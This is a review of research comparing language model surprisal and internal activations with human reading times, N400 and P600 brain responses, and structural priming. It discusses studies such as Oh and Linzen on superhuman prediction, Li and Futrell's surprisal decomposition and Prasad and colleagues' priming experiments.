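Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that recent models fit reading times worse because they predict words better than readers can. If a word is unexpected for a reader but predictable for a model, the model's surprisal is too low to account for the time the reader spends on it. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) links the problem to rare words. Larger and longer-trained models underestimate how long people take to read them.

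Models have several advantages over readers. An English-speaking child has met at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models also remember text far better, sometimes after only a few exposures. And a transformer can access every earlier word in its context window without decay, while readers soon forget the exact words they have read.

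Names show the effect of long-term memory. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born can't predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but a model that has memorised the fact can. Oh and Linzen cite an analysis of reading times in which proper names were much more predictable to models than to readers, and the gap was wider for larger models. In another study, some training on biology and physics textbooks improved a model's fit to readers who knew those subjects, but too much training made it worse.

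Models have access to earlier text, so when a passage appears a second time, they give its words probabilities close to 1. People predicted the repeated words much less accurately, and their reading sped up less than it would have if they had remembered the passage word for word.

Oh and Linzen also discuss garden-path sentences, which lead readers to expect the wrong structure. In "The old man the boat", most readers take "the old man" to be a person and then can't find the verb, which is "man". Such sentences can be very hard for people, but models' surprisal predicts only mild difficulty. Oh and Linzen suggest that a transformer may have enough memory to track several structures at once.

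Oh and Linzen call this evidence preliminary. Most of it comes from natural texts, in which nobody varied what readers knew or had to remember. They propose measuring how long people take to read factual sentences and then asking them whether they knew the facts. To test short-term memory, they suggest texts that mention a list of items and return to it later, varying the length of the list and the amount of text in between.

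### Making models less powerful

Oh and Linzen's simplest remedy is to train models on about as much text as a person encounters. Researchers in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, already train models on 100 million words or fewer, though it is not yet known whether this solves the memory problems. Another remedy is to reward a model for predicting words close in meaning to the correct one. A reader who doesn't know that Elvis was born in Tupelo still expects a city, whereas a model that has learned this fact may give other cities very little probability. Researchers could also try to remove facts that most readers would not know from a trained model.

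Oh and Linzen suggest modeling the limits of short-term memory by restricting a transformer's access to earlier words. In several studies, surprisal fit reading times better when the model received only a few recent words or gave them more weight. This supports Oh and Linzen's account, but Michaelov and Levy would expect the same result if reading times mainly reflect short word sequences. Forgetting and shallow prediction both reduce the influence of earlier text, so the better fit isn't evidence for one over the other.

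Oh and Linzen also recommend a return to recurrent networks, whose fixed-size state may make them forget more like people do. *Revenge of the Fallen* gives this idea little support so far. Michaelov and colleagues compared Pythia with two newer recurrent networks, RWKV and Mamba, of similar sizes and trained on the same text. RWKV also gives earlier words less weight, as human memory might. Yet Pythia fit both eye-tracking datasets at least as well as either recurrent network at every size, and Mamba's disadvantage was statistically significant in both.

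The recurrent networks fit the N400 slightly better than the transformers. A recurrent network had the best fit in all six datasets, although no difference between architectures was significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage was also less clear between models with similar perplexity. Transformers had fit the N400 better than LSTMs in earlier work, but they were often larger or trained on more text. In the newer comparison, architecture mattered much less than size or perplexity, so differences in size may explain part of the transformers' earlier advantage.

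### Does the argument apply to the N400?

A model that predicts the next word better than people do is not necessarily a poor guide to their responses. Michaelov cites a comparison in which even a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 predicted the next word better than any of the 60 people tested. Pythia models several times that size, with similar amounts of training, probably also predict better than people, and they fit the N400 better than the smaller Pythia models.

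The sentences in N400 experiments may rarely be the kind where large models predict words better than people do. They are usually short, contain common words, and don't depend on obscure facts or on details from many pages earlier. On such sentences, a large model's better knowledge of everyday events can bring its predictions closer to people's. The sentence about Elvis does depend on an obscure fact, so I expect "Tupelo" to elicit a large N400 in readers who don't know that fact, despite its low surprisal in a large model.

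### Moving forward and looking back

Reading time combines different processes. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult sentences, including garden-path sentences such as "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation". Until readers reach "deserves", the suspect seems to be showing someone the file. Adding "that" after "showed" removes the ambiguity, so the extra time people spend without "that" measures how much being misled slows them down.

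Timkey and colleagues took surprisal from 409 models and model versions, including LSTMs, transformers and Mamba. They estimated from ordinary sentences how much reading slows with each bit of surprisal, and used that estimate to predict the extra difficulty of the garden-path sentences. The table gives averages over three types of garden path, at the word that reveals the correct structure ("deserves" in the example) and at the word after it.

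| Increase caused by the ambiguity | People, revealing word | Closest model | People, next word | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of looking back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Time before passing the word, when readers looked back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal accounted well for the delay when readers kept moving forward, except in one type of garden path, where it predicted only a third of the delay at the next word. It greatly underestimated how often readers looked back and how long they then took. No single curve relating surprisal to reading time could fix this, because readers who looked back took an average of 1,840 milliseconds to get past the relevant word in garden-path sentences, but only 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences with the same range of surprisal (12 to 15 bits).

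Larger and longer-trained models predicted even smaller garden-path effects, but models that randomly forgot earlier words did no better. Networks with explicit grammatical structures performed about the same whether they could keep one possible analysis or 1,000. This counts against Oh and Linzen's suggestion that excess memory explains the garden-path results, at least for the kinds of memory limit tested so far. Both also co-wrote the eye-tracking study, which attributes the extra difficulty to detecting and repairing a mistaken structure.

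An earlier experiment that combined EEG with eye tracking suggests a similar division in the brain's responses. Anomalous words at the end of a sentence elicited an N400 whether or not readers looked back, but a large P600 appeared only when they did. Surprisal may therefore capture the first response to a word, including the N400, but not the work of repairing an interpretation.

### The most human-like model depends on the measure

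In general, large, fully trained Pythia models fit the N400 best, but Pythia models stopped at about 2 billion tokens of training fit reading times in natural text best. None of them comes close to matching how people reread after a garden path. *The more human-like the language model* uses "human-like" to mean a close fit to the N400, and OPT-6.7B was one of its two best models on that measure. In reading-time studies, however, smaller OPT models did better than larger ones. A claim that one model is more human-like than another therefore needs to specify the human measure and the kind of text.

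Larger models can fit the N400 better but brain-imaging data worse. Brain-imaging researchers often use a model's internal vectors as predictors, and larger models have longer vectors, from 512 to 5,120 numbers per word in the Pythia models tested. More predictors can improve a fit even if the model has learned nothing useful. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) controlled for this and found that larger models fit both reading times and brain-imaging data worse. The N400 results do not have this problem, because surprisal is a single number per word whatever the size of the model.

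These trends may not continue in frontier models, the most capable current systems. Michaelov and Bergen, Michaelov and Levy, and Timkey and colleagues all used models with at most 12 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning changes a model's probabilities to favour useful answers, so they may no longer reflect how likely people are to write a word. A poor fit could then come from the tuning rather than the model's size. Comparing the same model before and after tuning would separate the two effects.

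Many frontier models are available only through their developers' services, which may return only text, or probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. Researchers then can't directly calculate surprisal for the unlikely words that N400 experiments depend on. They could sample many continuations and count how often a word appears, but a word with a surprisal of 15 bits would appear only about once in 33,000 samples. Asking the model to rate how predictable a word is would be easier, but its ratings may not match the probabilities it uses to produce text. Without access to the training text and to saved copies of the model from earlier in training, researchers also can't check whether it has seen the test sentences or repeat the comparison that revealed the turning point at 2 billion tokens.

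## Looking for the N400 inside a model

Surprisal depends only on the probability a model gave a word before reading it, so it doesn't measure how the model processes the word. GPT-2, for example, assigns a probability to "socks" after reading only "He spread the warm bread with". The N400 is part of the brain's response to the word itself, and a P600 may follow. Some researchers have therefore looked for a closer counterpart to the N400 in a model's internal activity, or have divided surprisal into parts that might correspond to successive brain responses.

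### The change in internal activation

The Sentence Gestalt model, which James McClelland and colleagues published in 1989, is a neural network that learns to represent the event a sentence describes. After each word it updates a list of activations, called the gestalt, which a second part of the network uses to answer questions about the event. After each word of the training sentence "The boy ate soup during lunch", the network has to identify who acted, what he did, what he ate and when, even before "soup" has appeared. It therefore learns to predict the likely parts of an event.

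In 2018 Milena Rabovsky and two colleagues proposed that the N400 reflects how much a word changes the gestalt. Their measure, the semantic update, is the sum of the absolute changes in all the units:

semantic update = Σᵢ |aᵢ(n) − aᵢ(n − 1)|

Here aᵢ(n) is the activation of unit i after word n. Suppose three units have activations of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 after "I take coffee with cream and". If "sugar" changes them to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the update is 0.1. If "dog" changes them to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, the update is 1.4. The update can differ from surprisal. If a reader expects "sofa" and reads "couch", the word may be improbable and so have high surprisal, but the update should be small because the sentence still describes the same event.

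The 2018 version learned from simple sentences about an artificial world. The size of its updates varied with cloze probability, relatedness, word frequency and repetition. Updates rose only slightly for "At breakfast, the eggs eat", much as the N400 hardly responds to reversed roles, and the network still treated the eggs as the thing eaten. With more training, the difference in update between sensible and senseless words grew and then shrank, as the N400 effect does over a person's life, while the corresponding difference in the network's answers grew throughout. This is evidence that the N400 corresponds better to the network's internal activity than to its output.

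However, researchers who invent a training world also decide which events are common in it. Harm Brouwer and colleagues built a related network in which the N400 is the change in a layer that retrieves word meanings and the P600 is the change in a layer that combines them. According to *Decomposition of surprisal*, when Ettinger changed how often particular pairs of participants occurred in the training data, this network stopped producing the right ERP pattern.

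### Semantic update in real text

In *Predicting the N400 ERP component using the Sentence Gestalt model*, Lopopolo and Rabovsky (2021) replaced the artificial world with about 2 million sentences from the British National Corpus, with roles labelled by software, and trained a larger version of the model on them. They tested it on EEG recordings that Frank and colleagues had used to study surprisal, taken from 24 people reading sentences from novels. Larger semantic updates went with larger N400s. Adding semantic update to a regression that included surprisal greatly improved the fit (χ² = 79.03), but the surprisal values came from n-gram models built with the SRILM toolkit, which are a weak baseline.

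For a fairer comparison, Rabovsky, Lopopolo and Schad (2024), in *Interindividual differences in predicting words versus sentence meaning*, trained an LSTM to predict the next word in the same text and matched it as closely as possible to the Sentence Gestalt model in size and design. With both measures in one regression, the standardised effect was 0.055 for semantic update (95 per cent interval 0.036 to 0.074) and 0.042 for surprisal (0.013 to 0.072). Each measure explains something the other does not, but the intervals overlap too much to show which is better. The comparison also does not show whether semantic update would add anything to surprisal from a large transformer, which fits the N400 better than surprisal from an LSTM.

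Word position could explain part of the result. Both the N400 and the semantic update tend to shrink over the course of a sentence, the update much more strongly. In Lopopolo and Rabovsky's analysis, the coefficient for position was 0.71 when they predicted semantic update and 0.06 when they predicted the N400. Neither study included position in the regressions that compared semantic update with surprisal. Any quantity that declines through a sentence would fit the N400 to some extent, whether or not it has to do with meaning, though the N400 may shrink precisely because later words change the meaning less.

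Rabovsky and colleagues also tested whether readers differ. Larger semantic updates went with larger N400s in all 24 people, but higher surprisal went with smaller N400s in five of them. They estimate that both measures affect the N400 in 42 per cent of people, semantic update alone in 38 per cent and surprisal alone in 20 per cent. Readers with a strong effect of one measure tended to have a weak effect of the other (r = −0.65), which might mean that some people mainly predict meanings and others also predict words. I am cautious about this interpretation. When two predictors are positively correlated, random error that raises one coefficient tends to lower the other, so separate regressions for each person would show some trade-off even if everyone read in the same way. The mixed-effects estimate of −0.65 is meant to separate real differences from such error, but with 24 people its interval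 is wide, from −1.00 to −0.15.

Lindborg and Rabovsky applied the idea to GPT-2 in *Meaning in brains and machines* (2021). In one quantitative and four qualitative experiments, changes in the model's internal state matched several N400 effects but not all. One difficulty is that GPT-2, as a transformer, has a separate list of numbers for each token instead of a single gestalt, and the lists for earlier tokens do not change when a new word arrives. Researchers can compare the lists for two successive tokens, but these differ partly because the words differ, even if the second word hardly changes the meaning of the sentence. GPT-2 also learned to predict words, not to answer questions about events.

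### Splitting surprisal between the N400 and the P600

In *Decomposition of surprisal*, Jiaxuan Li and Richard Futrell keep surprisal as the measure of total effort but divide it between two brain responses. They assume that a reader first forms a rough interpretation of a word and then corrects it if necessary. In "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote", the reader may at first read "antidote" as "anecdote".

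Let x be the word on the page and p₀(w) the probability the reader gave to each word w before seeing it. Let d(w, x) be a distance that grows as w and x differ more in spelling and meaning. The reader wants new probabilities, p(w), that keep the average distance from x small. But taking in information requires effort, which Li and Futrell measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones:

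D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / p₀(w)]

To balance the two aims, we minimise the average distance plus 1/λ times the divergence. Setting the derivative for each p(w) to zero makes ln [p(w) / p₀(w)] equal to −λd(w, x) plus a constant, so

p_λ(w) = p₀(w) e^(−λd(w, x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and λ sets the depth of processing. At λ = 0 the reader ignores the word and keeps the old probabilities. As λ grows without limit, p(x) approaches 1 and the divergence approaches ln [1 / p₀(x)], which is the word's surprisal. A moderate λ gives the rough interpretation. Surprisal therefore splits into two parts:

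shallow surprisal = D(p_λ‖p₀)

deep surprisal = −ln p₀(x) − D(p_λ‖p₀)

Li and Futrell propose that the N400 is proportional to shallow surprisal and the P600 to deep surprisal.

Suppose the reader gives "anecdote" a probability of 0.96, and "antidote" and "hearse" 0.02 each. The distance between "anecdote" and "antidote" is 4, the distance between "hearse" and either of them is 8, and λ = 1. If the word on the page is "antidote", the weight of "anecdote" is 0.96 × e⁻⁴ = 0.0176 and the weight of "antidote" is 0.02. Dividing each weight by their total gives a probability of 0.47 for "anecdote" and 0.53 for "antidote". The divergence from the old probabilities is 0.53 × ln(0.53/0.02) + 0.47 × ln(0.47/0.96), which is about 1.41. The surprisal of "antidote" is −ln 0.02 = 3.91, which leaves 2.50 for the P600. "Hearse" has the same surprisal but looks nothing like "anecdote", so the reader accepts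 it almost at once and nearly all the effort falls on the N400.

The table compares these invented figures with Li and Futrell's averages for an experiment by Rachel Ryskin and colleagues that used such sentences.

| Last word | Example: shallow | Example: deep | Average in the experiment: shallow | Average in the experiment: deep | Response in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anecdote | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.08 | Baseline |
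| antidote | 1.41 | 2.50 | 2.63 | 1.39 | Reduced N400, and a P600 |
| hearse | 3.77 | 0.15 | 4.74 | 0.21 | N400 |

### Which patterns the split reproduces

Li and Futrell took p₀ from GPT-2 and tested the split on materials from several earlier studies. The next table shows how much each kind of problem raised the two parts of surprisal compared with the normal sentences. It also gives the human responses as Li and Futrell list them.

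| Problem sentence | Response in people | Rise in shallow surprisal | Rise in deep surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hearty meal was devouring | P600 | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| The dusty tabletop was devouring | N400 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| The victims reported the robbery police | P600 | 0.85 | 3.79 |
| The victims reported the robbery to markets | N400 | 6.87 | 0.15 |
| The victims reported the robbery markets | N400 and P600 | 6.33 | 0.53 |
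| … to the library to borrow a page | Reduced N400 | 4.92 | 0.06 |
| … to the library to borrow a hook | Reduced N400, and a P600 | 4.93 | 0.93 |
| … to the library to borrow a sofa | N400 | 5.75 | 0.08 |
| … which waitress the customer had served | P600 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| … which neighbor the landlord had evicted (normal: exterminator) | N400 and P600 | 1.40 | 0.09 |

The split handles several cases that ordinary surprisal gets wrong. "Devouring" after "meal" needs only a new ending to make sense, so it mostly raises deep surprisal. "Hook" benefits from looking like "book", which the LSTMs' whole-word probabilities could not capture. Role reversal remains a problem, because "served" should have left shallow surprisal unchanged but raised it nearly as much as "evicted" did.

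Some of the success comes from choices that Li and Futrell made. They set λ separately for most experiments, at values from 0.6 to 2, by judging which simulated pattern looked best. They also had GPT-3 generate ten corrections for each sentence, rescaled GPT-2's probabilities to sum to one across the candidates, and divided the resulting surprisal instead of GPT-2's own. GPT-2's own surprisal for "served" and similar verbs averaged 5.49 in the reversed order and 5.50 in the normal one, so the difference in the table depends on GPT-3's corrections. The instructions to GPT-3 even included "The hearty meal was devouring" as an example, with "devoured" as the answer, and a library sentence in which "hook" becomes "book".

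Trial-by-trial regressions are a better test. In three experiments, shallow surprisal predicted the N400 slightly better than undivided, rescaled surprisal did. Deep surprisal significantly predicted the P600 in two of the three, and undivided surprisal in none. But the P600 result depended on how Li and Futrell chose the candidate corrections. Deep surprisal predicted the P600 in one experiment when the normal sentences were the only candidates, and in none when the candidates were 300 words with similar spellings, similar meanings or high probabilities.

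The theory also implies that if surprisal stays the same, a larger N400 should come with a smaller P600. Li and Futrell found a very strong trade-off of this kind in all three experiments. However, voltages at neighbouring moments are related. A slow positive drift on one trial makes the N400 look smaller and the P600 look larger, so a trade-off could appear even if the two responses did not share a fixed amount of effort.

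Li and Futrell compared their account with Hartmut Fitz and Franklin Chang's proposal that the P600 reflects learning from prediction error. They calculated how strongly each word would push GPT-2's internal activations in training. This reproduced the order of the P600s in the experiments with the meal and robbery sentences, but not the patterns in the other experiments. Li and Futrell's decomposition is more closely related to the Sentence Gestalt model. If an interpretation is a list of activations with normally distributed uncertainty, shallow surprisal is proportional to the sum of the squared changes in those activations, whereas semantic update uses the absolute changes.

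Krieger and colleagues link the P600 to the whole of a word's unexpectedness, whereas the decomposition links it only to what remains after the N400. The two views make different predictions for words that are both unexpected and unrelated to the context, such as "menu" after John enters an apartment. Since "menu" resembles no likelier word there, the decomposition predicts a large N400 and little P600. In the experiment Krieger and colleagues describe, "menu" elicited a larger P600 both after John left the restaurant and after he entered the apartment, once the researchers had corrected for overlap with the N400. This result favours Krieger and colleagues' view if the correction is right.

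### Where a model registers a senseless word

*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) looks for the layers at which a model distinguishes sensible from senseless sentences. It tests Phi-2, a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers, on 1,520 sentences built on one template, such as "The baker near the school bakes bread" and "The baker near the school bakes sunlight". Half of the sentences are senseless because of their last word.

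For each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of sentence. Its only input was one number per sentence, the average of all the layer's activations over all the tokens. The probes did better than chance only in layers 18 to 30. The best result was in layer 22, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.723, which means that the probe would correctly rank a random pair of one senseless and one sensible sentence about 72 per cent of the time.

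The lower layers may still contain the information despite the failure there, because averaging discards nearly everything in them. Another measure in the study, the participation ratio, did show an early difference. It estimates how many independent directions the activations vary in. It is 10 if they vary equally in ten directions and close to 1 if they vary almost entirely in one. The ratio was higher for senseless sentences in layers 1 to 6, by up to 1.9, and slightly lower after layer 12. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the model first explores the problem and then settles on an interpretation, but the early difference might only reflect greater variety among the senseless nouns.

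The nouns could also explain the probe's success. "Sunlight" and "gravity" differ from "bread" and "murals" in any sentence, so a probe might detect the kind of noun rather than whether it fits. Using every noun in both sensible and senseless sentences would rule this out.

The study included no brain recordings, and its comparison with the N400 rests on the signal appearing late in both the model and the brain. But layers are steps in a calculation, so layer 22 of 32 does not correspond to any number of milliseconds. Every token passes through all 32 layers in the same order, whether it is expected or absurd, and the number of layers is a design decision. The brain also has loops that return information to earlier stages, and a transformer has none within a single pass. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou accept that depth translates into time only indirectly. They also suggest that models, like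 people, may judge meaning after grammar, but they could not test that order because none of their sentences had a grammatical error. Surprisal from later layers fits the N400 better than surprisal from earlier ones, and this is stronger evidence of a link with depth because it comes from human data.

Even a perfect probe would show only that a layer contains information, not that the model uses it. A probe can pick up any difference that helps it classify the text, including one that later layers ignore. For example, the attention head in GPT-2 that still found the right subject after a role reversal had little effect on the model's predictions. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They could change the activations in layer 22 so that the probe classifies "bakes sunlight" as sensible, and see whether Phi-2 then continues the text as if nothing were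 wrong.

### From a good fit to a shared computation

Other researchers use a model's internal activations to predict brain recordings, and some draw strong conclusions from a good fit. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper, cited by Krieger and colleagues, that brains and transformers both predict words before they arrive and then register the error. Part of their evidence was that a model's representation of a word predicts brain activity before the word begins. But simple word vectors and even the sounds of speech give the same result, and neither involves prediction by a model. This happens because neighbouring words in natural language are correlated.

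Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, asked how much of such a fit remains under stricter tests. The main brain data came from three datasets recorded during natural language: Brain Treebank (10 people with electrodes implanted in the brain), Podcast ECoG (9 people with electrodes on the brain's surface) and MEG-MASC (11 people whose brains' magnetic fields were recorded from outside the head). None of the tests used N400 amplitude. Jia tested six small models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B.

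Jia set four requirements:

- **Prediction.** The model's activations must predict new brain data better than simple properties of the stimulus do, and better than the best of several controls.
- **Pattern across the brain.** The model must relate to different recording sites in the way that brain recordings relate to each other.
- **Specific parts.** Removing one kind of information, such as surprisal, must harm the prediction of matching brain responses more than that of others.
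- **Reliability.** The fit must be reasonably close to the limit set by how consistent the brain recordings are.

One control shifts the model's activations in time, so they no longer match the words the person is hearing. If the shifted activations predict brain activity just as well, the fit must come from something like slow fluctuations in both signals, not from the words. The real activations predicted brain activity better than the simple properties did in 196 of 414 comparisons, but they did not beat the best control in any of those 196. No model met any of the four requirements.

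Jia checked that the tests could be passed. An artificial signal planted in the data met all four requirements, and recordings from one Brain Treebank session matched the pattern in another. The same kind of check failed for Podcast ECoG, where it compared recordings from different people.

I think the negative result is weaker evidence about language models than it seems. The models' predictions correlated positively with the brain data in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, although many earlier studies had found such correlations. The checks show that the recordings contain reliable signals, but not that this procedure can detect the fits that others have reported. Comparing the model with the best of several controls also puts the model at a disadvantage, because one control may score well by chance. Jia limits the conclusion to these models and datasets, and accepts that strict controls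 can remove some genuine effects of language.

Controls are still needed if the result is weak, because even single numbers such as surprisal and semantic update can fit the N400 for the wrong reason. For semantic update, an untrained network of the same design would be a useful control. Its state also changes with every word, but it has learned nothing about events. If its updates predicted the N400 as well as the trained network's, the fit could not be due to meaning.

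## Priming recurrent networks by retraining them

In people, priming is evidence that two sentences share part of their mental representation. Between about 2018 and 2020, researchers tested language models for the same effect mainly by fine-tuning a trained network briefly on sentences with one structure and measuring how far its surprisal fell on new sentences. Most later researchers have instead put the prime in the model's input.

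### Adapting to a text

Van Schijndel and Linzen (2018), in *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading*, wanted a model that adjusts its expectations to a text, as readers may do. They used the smaller of the two LSTMs that Michaelov and Bergen later tested on N400 experiments. After each sentence, they updated the network's weights:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient for each weight is the rate at which the sentence's average surprisal rises as that weight increases. Each update moves the weights against their gradients, so similar sentences become a little less surprising. The learning rate sets the size of the update.

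On ten stories, adaptation reduced the network's perplexity from 141.5 to 87.0, so it predicted the next word much better. Surprisal from the adapting network also better predicted how long 181 people took to read the stories. In a regression with surprisal from both versions, it strongly predicted reading times (t = 13.42), and surprisal from the original network no longer did (t = −1.31).

A network could improve this much by learning the names and topics in a story. To test for adaptation to syntax, van Schijndel and Linzen used garden-path sentences from a 2016 experiment by Alex Fine and Florian Jaeger, such as "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid". Until "conducted", the soldiers seem to be giving the warning, but they actually received it. Adding "who were" before "warned" removes the ambiguity. As the experiment went on, the ambiguity slowed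 readers less and raised the network's surprisal less. Both effects shrank quickly at first and then more slowly.

However, the human curve may have little to do with syntax. *Rapid Syntactic Adaptation in Self-Paced Reading* (Prasad and Linzen, 2021) showed that people speed up with practice at the task, and speed up most on the sentences they initially read most slowly. This alone would shrink the garden-path effect. A better test is whether people who have already read such sentences show a smaller effect than people who have read only other sentences. *Rapid Expectation Adaptation during Syntactic Comprehension* (Fine, Jaeger and colleagues, 2013) found such a difference, but it was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), and another group failed to replicate it with 423 people. Prasad and Linzen did find it with 642 people, but it was very small compared with the effect of practice.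 The network can't get faster at pressing a key with practice, so although its curve resembles the human one, the two probably have different main causes.

Van Schijndel and Linzen also fine-tuned the network on 100 DO datives mixed with 1,000 other sentences. They then tested it on the PO versions of the same datives, which shared their words but not their structure, and on 100 new DO datives, which shared the structure but no content words. At the best learning rate, perplexity fell by 94 per cent on the PO versions and 84 per cent on the new DO datives.

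This test lacks an important control, new PO datives with new words. The network learned from Wikipedia articles, which are unlike short sentences about boys throwing balls to dogs, so it may have adapted to the general style of those sentences. A larger improvement on new DO datives than on new PO ones would be evidence that it adapted to the DO structure.

### Seven structures with nearly the same words

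In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations in Neural Language Models*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) designed their study around the comparison between structures. They studied relative clauses, which modify a noun, such as "that the employee welcomed" in "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed". Such a clause contains what linguists call a gap, here after "welcomed", where the object would normally be. A reduced relative clause leaves out "that" or "that was".

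| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Object relative, unreduced | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country |
| Object relative, reduced | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country |
| Passive relative, unreduced | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country |
| Passive relative, reduced | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country |
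| Active subject relative | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings |
| Coordination, matched to the object and passive relatives | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country |
| Coordination, matched to the active subject relative | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings |

The two coordination structures are controls that contain nearly the same words as the relative clauses but have no gap. Many sentences with the first coordination structure make little sense because they keep the word order of the object and passive relatives.

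Prasad and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, using 223 verbs, 164 nouns, 78 adjectives and 24 adverbs. If every object relative had nine words and "that" in third place, a network could learn the length and position without learning anything about relative clauses. The researchers therefore varied the sentences by making 40 per cent of the nouns plural, giving half of the noun phrases an adjective, sometimes with a word such as "very" before it, and adding adverbs before or after some verbs. Each fine-tuning set had 20 sentences and each test set had 50, and the two shared only function words, such as "that" and "by", and a few modifiers.

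The researchers fine-tuned 75 LSTMs in five sizes. Each had been trained on 2, 10 or 20 million tokens of Wikipedia, with five separate samples of text for each amount.

### The adaptation measure

Let S(Y) be a network's average surprisal per word on test sentences with structure Y, and S_X(Y) the same average after fine-tuning on sentences with structure X. The raw adaptation effect is the fall in surprisal:

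A(Y | X) = S(Y) − S_X(Y)

A positive value means that X primed Y. But surprisal fell further on sentences that were more surprising to begin with, so an unusual structure could seem similar to X merely because it left more room for improvement. Prasad and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship and found that each extra unit of initial surprisal added 0.061 to the fall. They subtracted that part:

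AE(Y | X) = A(Y | X) − 0.061 × (S(Y) − mean initial surprisal)

Suppose fine-tuning on X reduces surprisal by 0.80 bits for Y and 0.75 bits for Z. If Y's surprisal started 1 bit above the mean and Z's started 1 bit below it, correcting for that difference changes the effects to 0.74 for Y and 0.81 for Z, so Z counts as more similar to X. Repeating this for every pair of structures shows which ones the networks treat as similar.

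### Which structures grouped together

The table shows how much larger the corrected effect was for the more similar test sentences. The differences follow from the published regression coefficients.

| Fine-tuned on | More similar test sentences | Compared with | Difference in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven structures | Same structure | Other structures | 0.20 to 0.51 |
| Coordination | The other kind of coordination | Relative clauses | 0.35 |
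| A relative clause | Other kinds of relative clause | Coordination | 0.08 |
| An object or passive relative | Same type (object or passive), different reduction | Different in both | 0.14 |
| An object or passive relative | Different type, same reduction | Different in both | 0.09 |

Prasad and colleagues infer that the networks organise these sentences in a hierarchy. Sentences with the same specific structure are closest together, followed by relative clauses that share a feature such as being passive or reduced, and then by relative clauses in general. Sentences with coordination are further away.

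The word "hierarchy" is a little strong, because the groups overlap and do not form a strict tree. A reduced passive clause shares one feature with other passive clauses and the other with reduced object clauses. Any measure that counts shared features would give much the same pattern, even if the features were as simple as containing "by" or "that". The grouping of all relative clauses, which would require the most abstract knowledge, also has the smallest difference.

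### Shared words, word order and length

All the passive relatives contain "by", all the unreduced relatives contain "that", and all the coordination sentences contain "and". To test whether these function words explained the map, Prasad and colleagues repeated the procedure with networks that had no earlier training. These networks had learned only from the 20 sentences, so any grouping had to come from the function words. A well-trained network changes less after 20 sentences than an untrained one, so the researchers divided the effect on sentences inside a group by the effect on sentences outside it and compared these ratios.

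Trained networks had higher ratios than untrained ones for sentences with the same kind of relative clause and for sentences that matched in whether the relative clause was reduced. The two did not differ for relative clauses as a whole. The untrained networks apparently distinguished relative clauses from coordination by the absence of "and", so the top level of the hierarchy may depend on that one word.

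Two other results make it harder to interpret the map as syntactic knowledge. The ratios were lower in networks trained on more text, and networks that treated object relatives as more similar to other relatives were no better at choosing "swims" over "swim" after "The farmer that the parents love".

The untrained networks do not rule out word order as an explanation, because a trained network has already learned which words tend to follow each other. In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) therefore gave the same test to two kinds of model that could not have used the syntax of the fine-tuning sentences. The first were n-gram models, which use at most the three preceding words. The second were LSTMs fine-tuned on the same sentences with the words in random order, then tested on normal sentences.

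Both the n-gram models and the LSTMs with scrambled input passed the main test for six of the seven structures. The n-gram models failed on unreduced passive relatives, where the LSTMs showed their largest relative difference. Kodner and Gupta suggest that short word sequences and similar vocabulary together produced the original result. They accept that the effects were smaller than in the original study, but point out that Prasad and colleagues did not say how large an effect must be to count as evidence of syntax.

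Scrambling the fine-tuning sentences removed surprisingly little of the effect for the features of relative clauses. In the original study, the effect was 0.31 larger when sentences matched in both type and reduction than when they matched in neither. With scrambled input the difference was 0.22, so around two thirds of it did not depend on word order. Kodner and Gupta attribute this to related vocabulary, since nouns and verbs that make sense together also tend to occur in similar contexts. But scrambled sentences also keep their function words, and "by" and "was" may be enough to produce the remaining difference.

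Sentence length is a less likely explanation. Without modifiers, the relative-clause examples have 8 to 11 words, and optional modifiers could add about eight more. Five of the seven examples, including both kinds of coordination, have nine words without modifiers, so length alone could not have distinguished those five. The measure also averages surprisal over words, so longer sentences do not automatically count for more. However, no control in the original study rules out short word sequences as an explanation.

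Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020), in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*, replied that the method works if researchers compare the effect with a suitable baseline. They fine-tuned five LSTMs on sentences with a filler, such as "what" in "What does Leslie like?", and a later gap. Acceptable sentences and unacceptable ones, such as "What does Sam wonder who solved?", primed each other more than shuffled sentences did. This suggests that the LSTMs share a representation of the link between filler and gap across both kinds of sentence.

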